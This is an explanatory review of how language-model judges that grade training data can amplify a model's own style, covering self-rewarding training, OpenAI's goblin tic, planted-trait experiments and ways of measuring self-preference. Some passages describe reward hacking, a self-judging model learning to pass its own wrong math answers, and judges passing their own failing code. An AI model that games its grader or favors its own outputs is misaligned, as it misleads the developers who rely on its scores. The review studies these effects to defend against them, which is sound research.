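# Mixed-family judge panels and human reference data as defenses against a model amplifying its own style in training

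## How can a model's own style grow when it grades its training data?

A large language model writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a vast body of text, which teaches it language and many facts. They then train it on a much smaller set of example answers and judgments of answers to make it a usable assistant. People once supplied most of those judgments. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described the supply of human judgments as a bottleneck, and language models now do much of the grading.

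A language model acts as a *judge* when it scores an answer or picks the better of two. Judges tend to favor text that resembles their own, perhaps because such text is easier for them to predict. This becomes a training problem when the verdicts shape the next version of the same model. If answers containing a certain phrase win slightly more often than they deserve, the phrase will appear slightly more often in the next model's answers, where the judge can reward it again. The same could happen to formatting, length or tone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly related to what the situation calls for. The research it reviews suggests that preference training is a plausible source of overused words, though the mechanism remains unsettled.

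Researchers have tried four main defenses: using judges from several developers, hiding who wrote an answer, correcting statistically for length and formatting, and using fixed sets of human writing or verdicts. Each defense acts at a particular step of training, so this section describes those steps first.

### How verdicts become training

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers by making them more likely in response to their prompts. Preference training instead uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the model to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. An older method uses many pairs to train a separate *reward model* that gives any answer a numerical score, and the original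 model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. When the pairs come from people, this older method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and basic instruction following, and preference training as largely about style. A judge with its own stylistic preferences therefore influences the stage that most shapes how a model writes.

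Yuan and colleagues gave an early and very clear version of the full loop. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from the company Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples plus 1,630 examples of grading. Then they ran these steps:

1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers average the grades.
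3. The highest and lowest scorers form a preference pair. If the scores tie, the researchers discard the pair.
4. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which writes and grades the next batch.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the training loop twice. The share of test prompts on which the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the grader, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Average answer length also rose, by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, so the last model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the first's. Yuan and colleagues questioned how much of the improvement came from length, and raised the possibility of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of improving the answer. Length doesn't seem to explain all of the gain, though. The researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison, and the model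 became a better judge, with its agreement with human rankings of answers rising from 78.7% to 81.7%.

Self-grading has since been used to train very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, describes dropping the conventional reward model for tasks whose answers a program cannot easily check. Instead, the model being trained scores its own answers against written criteria, and the same training improves both its judging and its writing. The developers report needing only a small set of human annotations.

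A model's style can also be reinforced by a judge from the same *family*, a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Developers often build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and it may inherit that model's stylistic preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that if a reward model favors the style of its own base model, a model trained against it may receive inflated scores regardless of the quality of its answers.

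A model can also pick up a judge's style preferences without grading its own data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares sample answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after DPO in which an ordinary reward model chose the preferred answers. After training, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. These few examples don't measure how large the effect is in general, but they do show the reward model's formatting preferences carrying over into the trained model.

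### A toy calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how a slight bias compounds. Suppose a verbal habit appears in a share *p* of a model's answers. The developer draws two answers at random and a judge picks the winner. If both answers have the habit, or neither does, the judge's bias toward it has no effect. If exactly one has it, that answer wins with probability 1/2 + *b*, where *b* is the size of the bias.

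Both answers have the habit with probability *p*², and exactly one has it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The share of winners with the habit is therefore

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1/2 + *b*) = *p* + 2*bp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the next model reproduces the winners exactly, with *p* = 10% and *b* = 0.1, so that the judge picks the answer with the habit 60% of the time instead of 50%. The share rises to 11.8% after one round, 13.9% after two and 16.3% after three. Growth is slow at first but speeds up until half the answers have the habit, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. The share passes 50% in the twelfth round and 90% in the twenty-second, and it keeps rising toward 100%. With *b* = 0 the share stays where it started, and with a negative *b* the habit dies out.

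SFT on the winners trains the model to show the habit as often as they do, which is 11.8% of the time in the first round. DPO also uses the losers, only 8.2% of which have the habit, and pushes the model toward whatever separates the two groups. DPO has no target rate, so a round of it could in principle raise the habit's rate above 11.8%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a model produces *K* samples, a chooser with a fixed taste picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. Better samples are more likely to be picked, but none is certain to be. The toy formula is the case of *K* = 2 with two levels of appeal. A larger *K* strengthens the selection. With the same 60–40 taste, one round takes the habit from 10% to 12.9% when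 the chooser picks from four samples, and to 14.3% as the number of samples grows without limit.

Their proof shows that the average appeal of the samples (strictly, the exponential of the reward) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance in appeal, and that this variance goes to zero in the long run. The model ends up producing only the most favored kind of sample that it could produce at the start, with the original proportions within that kind unchanged. In the toy case, every answer would eventually have the habit, while features that don't affect the judge's score would stay as varied as they were among the answers that had the habit at the start.

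This growth depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that each new model copies the selected data perfectly. In practice, models copy it imperfectly, and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated training usually did not amplify a trait, with a form of DPO as the main exception.

The other assumption is that the judge's taste stays fixed. When a model grades itself, each round of training also changes the judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related case, in which users' preferences shift along with the model, and identifies preference drift and a collapse of diversity as the risks. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) considers an extreme case of self-grading, in which the judge's score equals the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer. Each round then moves probability toward answers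 that were already likely. If real judges behave similarly, self-grading would mostly strengthen habits that are already in the majority. Other things equal, a phrase in 10% of answers would become rarer as the more common phrasing spread, and it would need some other advantage to grow.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) is the best public record of a habit growing in a deployed system. It traces how OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

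OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming. The company's routine tests had not flagged the habit, and it might well have gone unmeasured for longer without the researcher's request.

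The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

An instruction to be playful could explain some of that. To find out whether training was adding to it, OpenAI examined answers its models had produced during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature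 answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. (This figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favored creatures, not how strongly it favored them, so it is not the *b* of the toy formula.) OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness and ended up rewarding creature metaphors too.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as mentions rose under that instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The company concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training to the model's general behavior.

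The tic also spread through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the reward favored a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, which then became more frequent in the model's training outputs. Some of those outputs went into the SFT data, which made the model even more likely to produce it. A search of the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

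OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model even though it never shipped with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to telling it to stop. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex twice forbade talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction suppresses the mentions but doesn't remove the habit the model learned in training.

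This is strong evidence for the loop. A reward that accidentally favored a habit made it more frequent, and reusing model outputs gave the habit a path into a later model. It is much weaker evidence about self-grading, because OpenAI does not state which model supplied the Nerdy reward. The scorer could have been related to the model in training or quite different from it, and the steps OpenAI describes would work either way. The repairs also required someone to know which words to look for. Filtering for "goblin" is simple once someone has noticed the word, but there is no such keyword for a drift in sentence rhythm or in the level of flattery.

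### Where the four defenses act

In a *mixed-family panel*, judges from different model families choose the winning answers by voting or averaging their scores, which is meant to reduce the influence of any one family's particular tastes. *Authorship blinding* removes names, labels or stylistic clues about who wrote an answer before the judge sees it, although in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, seven of eight judges still favored their own answers under blinding. *Length control* and *style control* subtract the estimated effect of length or formatting from the score before the winner is chosen. A *human anchor set* is a body of human-written text or human judgments that stays the same in every round. Developers can add the text to the training data to dilute the model's own winning answers, or use the judgments to correct the judge against a standard from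 outside the loop.

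## How often does this growth happen in experiments?

In experiments, a model that trains repeatedly on its own text usually keeps its habits at about the same strength or loses them, whereas in the toy calculation any bias in the judge takes over after enough rounds. Habits grow reliably when training uses preference pairs and each round starts from the previous round's model.

### Seven planted traits

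The broadest test is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Zephaniah Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) The researchers gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on examples. This "seed" model then wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about humanity, pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which here meant giving reckless financial advice. Several of these are tones of voice as much as beliefs, so the results are relevant to style, although none is as narrow as a favorite word.

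GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the strength of the trait in each model's answers to 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold filters out scoring noise, but it also excludes slow drift, such as a trait that rises by two points a round for six rounds.

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs, each round normally restarted from the original model, so only text passed from one round to the next. Traits mostly held steady or faded, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in setup. The luck trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new ones in each round, but with 26 planted examples it faded to almost nothing by the sixth round. More data per round made traits last longer, in some cases for 20 rounds, but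 did not make them grow.

Roe and colleagues then reran cases of growth with fresh randomness. Starting from the same seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When the researchers retrained the seed model too, only 1 of 170 did. This last figure understates how often growth happens, because many of the retrained seed models hardly had the trait to begin with. Two extra examples could turn a seed model that barely expressed hopelessness into one that expressed it often. The figure of 43 in 170 overstates how often growth happens, because it comes from settings that had already produced growth once.

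The researchers also trained models on free-form documents that earlier models had written, as a small-scale imitation of training on an internet full of AI text. They tested three of the traits on four models. Of 270 runs, 12 (about 4%) showed amplification.

Both of these procedures put everything the model wrote into the next round's data, without selection, which corresponds to *b* = 0 in the toy formula. The results therefore show that copying without a judge rarely makes a habit grow, but they don't count against the feedback loop.

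### Why restarting matters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave a different result. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, the luck and bliss traits grew strongly, in some runs almost to their maximum. Cynicism about humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The growth appeared over a wide range of training settings, and also when the rejected answers came from a recent model instead of the original.

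When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, meaning the training steps did not shrink during the round. Even then, scores stopped rising after the second round.

The reason is that DPO measures change against a frozen copy of the model, which in these experiments was whichever model the round began with. If every round continues from the last, the frozen copy changes too, and nothing keeps the model close to where it was five rounds ago. Suppose that one round of DPO can at most double the odds of a habit that starts in 10% of answers. The habit never gets past 18% if each round restarts from the original model, but if the rounds continue from one another and the odds double each time, it reaches 78% after five rounds. Real training is messier than this, but a restarted model always has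 only one round to change.

Restarting made much less difference in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns by imitation. Hopelessness followed a similar pattern whether or not each round of SFT started afresh, and a model that kept training on its own documents without restarts showed no significant amplification. This makes sense because a model that already matches the data it imitates has little left to learn from it.

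Amplified traits often damaged the writing. Some SFT models produced little but lucky emojis, while sycophantic ones repeated a template of praise, "You're not just X, you're Y". The damage from DPO was less visible. Coherence scores mostly stayed high and word variety at first increased, but average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth round, leaving strings of short consolations such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." For this reason, Roe and colleagues regard repeated DPO without restarts as the most concerning setting they studied. A developer who checked only for garbled or monotonous text could miss the change.

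The study doesn't use a judge, however. Its DPO procedure always marks the latest model's answers as chosen, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. Real judges would recognize and favor those answers less consistently, so the experiment shows that growth is possible under extreme pressure but gives little evidence of how common it is under ordinary pressure. The DPO experiments also used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per round.

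### When the model does the grading

Yuan and colleagues' 2024 self-rewarding training used a real judge and met both conditions for growth, since it trained on preference pairs and each round of DPO started from the previous round's model. Answers more than doubled in length over two rounds.

It's hard to say how much of this came from the model's own taste. Under the grading instructions, answers earned the fourth of five points for being "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" and well organized, so the researchers had in effect asked for some of the style they got. They also didn't run a comparison with a different model as the grader.

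Other experiments from 2024 suggest that this kind of growth can happen without self-grading. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a separate reward model chose the winners in repeated rounds of DPO. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the model's bias toward certain formatting patterns was about as strong as after a single conventional run on 60,000 pairs, and further rounds made it stronger. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* also used a separate reward model, and after three rounds without a length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's.

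A model's own reward can be biased in the same way. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scored a model's answers by how much more likely DPO training had made them. Before any correction, the winning answers in the first batch were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Together, these results make the lengthening in self-rewarding training look like an ordinary effect of repeated preference training against a biased grader. They don't show that a model lengthens its answers because it recognizes or prefers its own writing.

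*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge more cleanly. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained on those verdicts with DPO. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rate did not inflate when Zhou used the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers, so the cause was the judge's verdicts rather than preference training itself.

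The newly accepted wrong answers were cleanly structured and shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the model hadn't just learned to pad. Self-graded training can evidently strengthen whatever persuades the judge, including features no one would think to measure. The problem was much smaller when the model reasoned step by step and got most answers right, because that left few wrong answers for the judge to accept. Higher accuracy doesn't limit the growth of a style in the same way, since a correct answer can contain a verbal habit as easily as a wrong one.

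### When confidence is the reward

The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where a model's own log-probability serves as the score, also shows how fast likely answers take over. The speed depends on a penalty that holds each new model close to the old one. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of a round is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/λ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that only two answers are possible and λ = 2. If one has a probability of 60%, it rises to 65%, 71% and 80% over three rounds. If it starts at 10%, it falls to 3.6% and then 0.7%. A habit can therefore spread even if no one ever preferred it.

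In the theory, self-rewarding succeeds when the model puts nearly all its probability on its own most likely answer. The proof shows that the chance of falling short shrinks as the number of examples per round grows, and that the effect of an uncertain starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof doesn't require the most likely answer to be good, so a guarantee that self-rewarding "works" is also a guarantee that the model concentrates on answers it was already most likely to give.

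Experiments that reward the model's confidence give broadly similar results. He, Zuo and colleagues (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time. For 22 of them, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct. In longer runs on a large set of problems, accuracy rose and then fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

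The side effects on style depended on the reward formula. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the words made answers shorter, since every extra word lowers the product. Rewards that averaged confidence over the words led to repetition. Yuan and colleagues saw answers grow longer instead, which suggests that a judge working from written criteria does more than reward text to which it assigns a high probability. The theory can't show whether this is true, because it assumes that all answers have the same length. The analysis by He and colleagues also excludes judges that work from written criteria.

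*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a more extreme collapse. When a model rewarded itself on more than a certain number of problems at once, it came to give the same answer to all of them. Its self-assessed reward reached the maximum as its accuracy fell to chance. With fewer problems, it only became more confident in each answer. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed while others with identical settings did not, but models that were confident from the start never collapsed. A full-scale run can therefore fail even if a small pilot looked healthy.

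For open-ended writing, the best evidence comes from Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They rewarded a model for text to which a fine-tuned copy of it assigned high probability, and its writing became more formulaic and less varied. Yet in their test on Qwen2.5-7B, where models from Anthropic and OpenAI graded the writing, eight of nine benchmark scores rose. So scores from outside judges can improve while a model's style narrows. The reward was also slightly lower, on average, for sentences that a panel of language models had picked out as excellent than for ordinary ones.

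The problems a model trains on can also become less varied. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracked R-Zero, a method in which one model writes problems and another learns by solving them. A measure of how varied the problems' word pairs were fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but mainly because the problems had become far longer.

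None of these experiments directly tests whether a model uses its favorite phrases more often when it grades its own prose against written criteria. That would require counting the phrases after each training round. The concern about wording still rests on the growth of length and formatting, the planted traits, and incidents such as ChatGPT's goblins.

### When is a defense needed?

A developer who fine-tunes once on a model's unselected output has little reason to use a panel of judges. The risk of amplifying the model's style is highest when a judge with a consistent bias selects the preferred outputs over several rounds of preference training, and each round builds on the last. Confidence rewards carry a similar risk within a single long run, because each update rewards the model's own confidence.

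In repeated preference training, restarting is the obvious first thing to try. The latest model still writes the answers and a judge still picks the winners, but the resulting pairs train a fresh copy of the original model. This needs no extra judges or human data. It also doesn't require knowing which habits are bad, so it works even against habits no one has noticed.

The main drawback of restarting is that it limits good changes along with bad ones. The self-rewarding model improved in each round partly because it kept what it had learned in the round before. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only high-scoring answers as examples to imitate, which is safer according to the evidence above, but this did not help, whereas preference pairs did. A developer could recover some of the lost improvement by training the fresh copy for longer on more pairs, but the one setting in which planted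 traits grew despite restarts included a large dataset.

Restarting also does nothing about habits that travel through text. In the toy calculation, it makes no difference at all, because a fresh model that copies the winning answers perfectly picks up the habit at its new, higher rate. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation fine-tuned a fresh copy of its base model on a filtered pool of the previous generation's writing, and the models' vocabulary still became less varied, in some much faster than in others. (Those runs reused the same random seed for sampling in every generation, which may have sped up the loss.)

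Finally, restarting doesn't reduce the judge's bias, so each fresh copy still picks up one round of that bias. How much this matters with a real judge is unknown, because Roe and colleagues tested restarts without a judge, and Yuan and colleagues used a judge without restarts.

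## How can favoritism be told apart from sound judgment?

A judge that keeps picking its own answers may be biased, or it may write better answers. Counting its verdicts doesn't show which is true. The same problem arises when a developer tests a defense. If the model's own answers win less often after the developer replaces the judge, the new judge could be fairer, or it could be worse at recognizing good answers.

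In this report, *self-preference* means the support a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. *Family preference* means the same for answers by other models in the judge's family. Measuring either requires a stand-in for quality, and the results depend heavily on which stand-in researchers choose.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to measure favoritism can go badly wrong. The study used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures a judge's preference for its family. Each answer scored 1 for a win,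 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders.

Write *P*(*j*, *c*) for the average score that the judge from family *j* gives to answers by family *c*. The natural way to measure the bias of family *f* is to take its judge and compare the scores it hands out:

row score = *P*(*f*, *f*) − the average of *P*(*f*, *c*) over the other three families *c*.

The alternative is to take the family's answers and compare the judges who scored them:

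column score = *P*(*f*, *f*) − the average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judges *j*.

To see why these differ, split each score into parts: *P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *q*(*c*) + *e*(*j*, *c*). Here *q*(*c*) is how strong family *c*'s answers are in the eyes of all four judges together, and *e*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support that judge *j* in particular gives them. Both are departures from an average, so the *q* terms sum to zero, and so do the *e* terms for any one judge or any one family of answers. Substituting gives

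row score = 4/3 × [*q*(*f*) + *e*(*f*, *f*)]

column score = 4/3 × *e*(*f*, *f*).

The row score mixes the strength of a family's answers with the bias of its judge. In the column score the strength cancels.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and everyone else's 0.460, for a row score of 0.160. The other three judges also liked Qwen's answers and gave them 0.544, so the Qwen judge scored them only 0.076 higher than the other judges did. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and everyone else's 0.501, for a row score of −0.004. The other judges gave Yi's weaker answers only 0.421, so the Yi judge also scored its own family's answers 0.076 higher. The two judges had the same bias, but the row score was about twice that bias for Qwen and close to zero for Yi.

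All four column scores were positive, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The average stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the same idea to self-preference on medical questions, and every judge again ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it.

Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human judgments. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. On the 248 of these with complete data, adding the human verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family effect (from 0.370 to 0.382, in log-odds). This is weaker reassurance than it appears, because the design already cancels any quality difference that all four judges can see, which leaves little for a human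 quality label to remove. Neither the design nor the human check rules out that the Yi judge notices real merits in Yi's answers that the other judges miss. The column score also can't detect a preference that all four judges share equally, such as overrating long answers, because that cancels too.

A separate problem was that the winner changed in 55.4% of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Some of this could be indecision. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma's verdicts flipped on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that picks whichever answer comes first 88% of the time.

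Averaging over both orders keeps this habit from being mistaken for family preference. It also hides some real family preference, because a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as a draw. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points. This suggests that 6.7 points is somewhat low for judges whose verdicts depend on content, but 21.1 isn't a better estimate, because the stable pairs are a selected group, with far more from Qwen than from Gemma.

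### Is it a taste for familiar text?

The best-known explanation for self-preference comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They propose that judges favor text with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so the model would favor it when judging.

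Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Of the eight judges tested, GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The researchers then tested six open models whose probabilities were available. Four of them favored low-perplexity answers, those the judge found more predictable, more strongly than people did. This preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the answer. If that holds generally, a judge favors its own answers because they are predictable to it, and would favor equally predictable text from any source. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4 because its probabilities weren't available.

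*Who Judges Matters* found a similar pattern among models from the same family. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that they assigned to other text. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference in their statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

The researchers do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. In this kind of statistical model, a coefficient can change size when another predictor is added, even if neither predictor explains the other. More importantly, something else could make text both predictable and highly rated. For instance, two models from the same family may have learned the same conventions for what a good answer looks like. The judge would then find the answer easy to predict and also score it well, without the predictability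 causing the high score. Predictable text may even be better by standards the judge is right to apply. Testing whether familiarity causes the bias would take an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria, then looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. On programming tasks, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as those of an unrelated model. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical conversations and slightly below 1 for instruction following. The bias was clearer when a judge recognized the output as its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges'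 preference for English over other languages. Perplexity correlated only modestly with the verdicts (around −0.3 to −0.4), and the preference remained when perplexity was equal.

Whether familiarity causes self-preference matters in self-rewarding training, where all the competing answers come from the same model. A judge that favored answers simply because they were its own would favor them all equally, so the bias would cancel. A bias toward predictable text would still favor the more typical answers, so familiarity is the form of self-preference that could amplify a model's style from round to round. A bias based on authorship alone would matter mainly when answers from several models compete for a place in the training data.

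### Other ways to hold quality fixed

An answer key is the cleanest stand-in for quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, factual knowledge and programming. Stronger models picked themselves more often, and those choices were mostly justified. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time.

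Yet when that model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its answer was seldom the wrong one. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced these errors, and models trained for long reasoning made even fewer.

Most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked against an answer key. For such tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of three outside models, called the gold judgment. It measures bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judgment gave them 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested mild self-preference,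 because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judgment is itself imperfect, and matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 pairs.

Under this measure, poor judging can look like favoritism. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. But a judge that picks at random gives itself about half the wins, far more than a tiny model should win against a large one, so guessing alone could produce the 41.7-point score.

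In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried instead to remove quality differences from the comparison. Two models that took no other part in the experiment graded 2,000 answers by 20 other models on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers to the same prompt as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

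LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked itself in 74.1% of these pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral.

These pairs are only roughly equal. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance, although the method matched human experts' groupings on 79.8% of deliberately close cases. The baseline treats each answer in a pair as the designated one in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is stable. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a general taste in style, contrary to what Yang and colleagues suggest. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them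 will still appear to prefer itself.

### How much self-preference is left?

A judge that got a math problem wrong may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer, so the finding that Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 86% of the time may reflect confusion rather than favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the self-preference in earlier studies was confusion of this kind.

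One test takes a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's. It replaces the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to that opponent, and measures how much support the judge gives the replacement. It counts as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer. Researchers reran four earlier experiments this way, covering 37,448 comparisons, and concluded that an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference came from the judges' uncertainty about hard questions. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. For example, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model had been guessing on general instructions. It gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of its support, but after the correction its self-preference was −0.2 points.

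The bias that remains after the correction varies by model and task. Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by about 20 points on math and 19 on factual questions, though the math figure is based on only 20 problems. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias than smaller ones, and more bias remained on general instructions, translation and truthfulness than on math and code. The 99% average reduction on math obscures this variation because it combines Qwen2.5-72B with several models that, after the correction, favored other models' wrong answers over their own.

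The correction may also remove some real favoritism. Wataoka and colleagues propose that a judge favors familiar text whoever wrote it. If so, a replacement that sounds like the judge gets the same undeserved support as the judge's own text, and the subtraction cancels it out.

The strongest evidence that a real bias remains comes from the programming results of Pombal and colleagues. Judges had to decide whether code would pass a given test, and their answers were checked by running the code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of failures by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of that gap could be because a better programmer makes subtler mistakes. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. GPT-5 was an extreme case, and most judges had ratios below 2. The result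 also may not be favoritism in the ordinary sense, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may well misread it the same way when grading.

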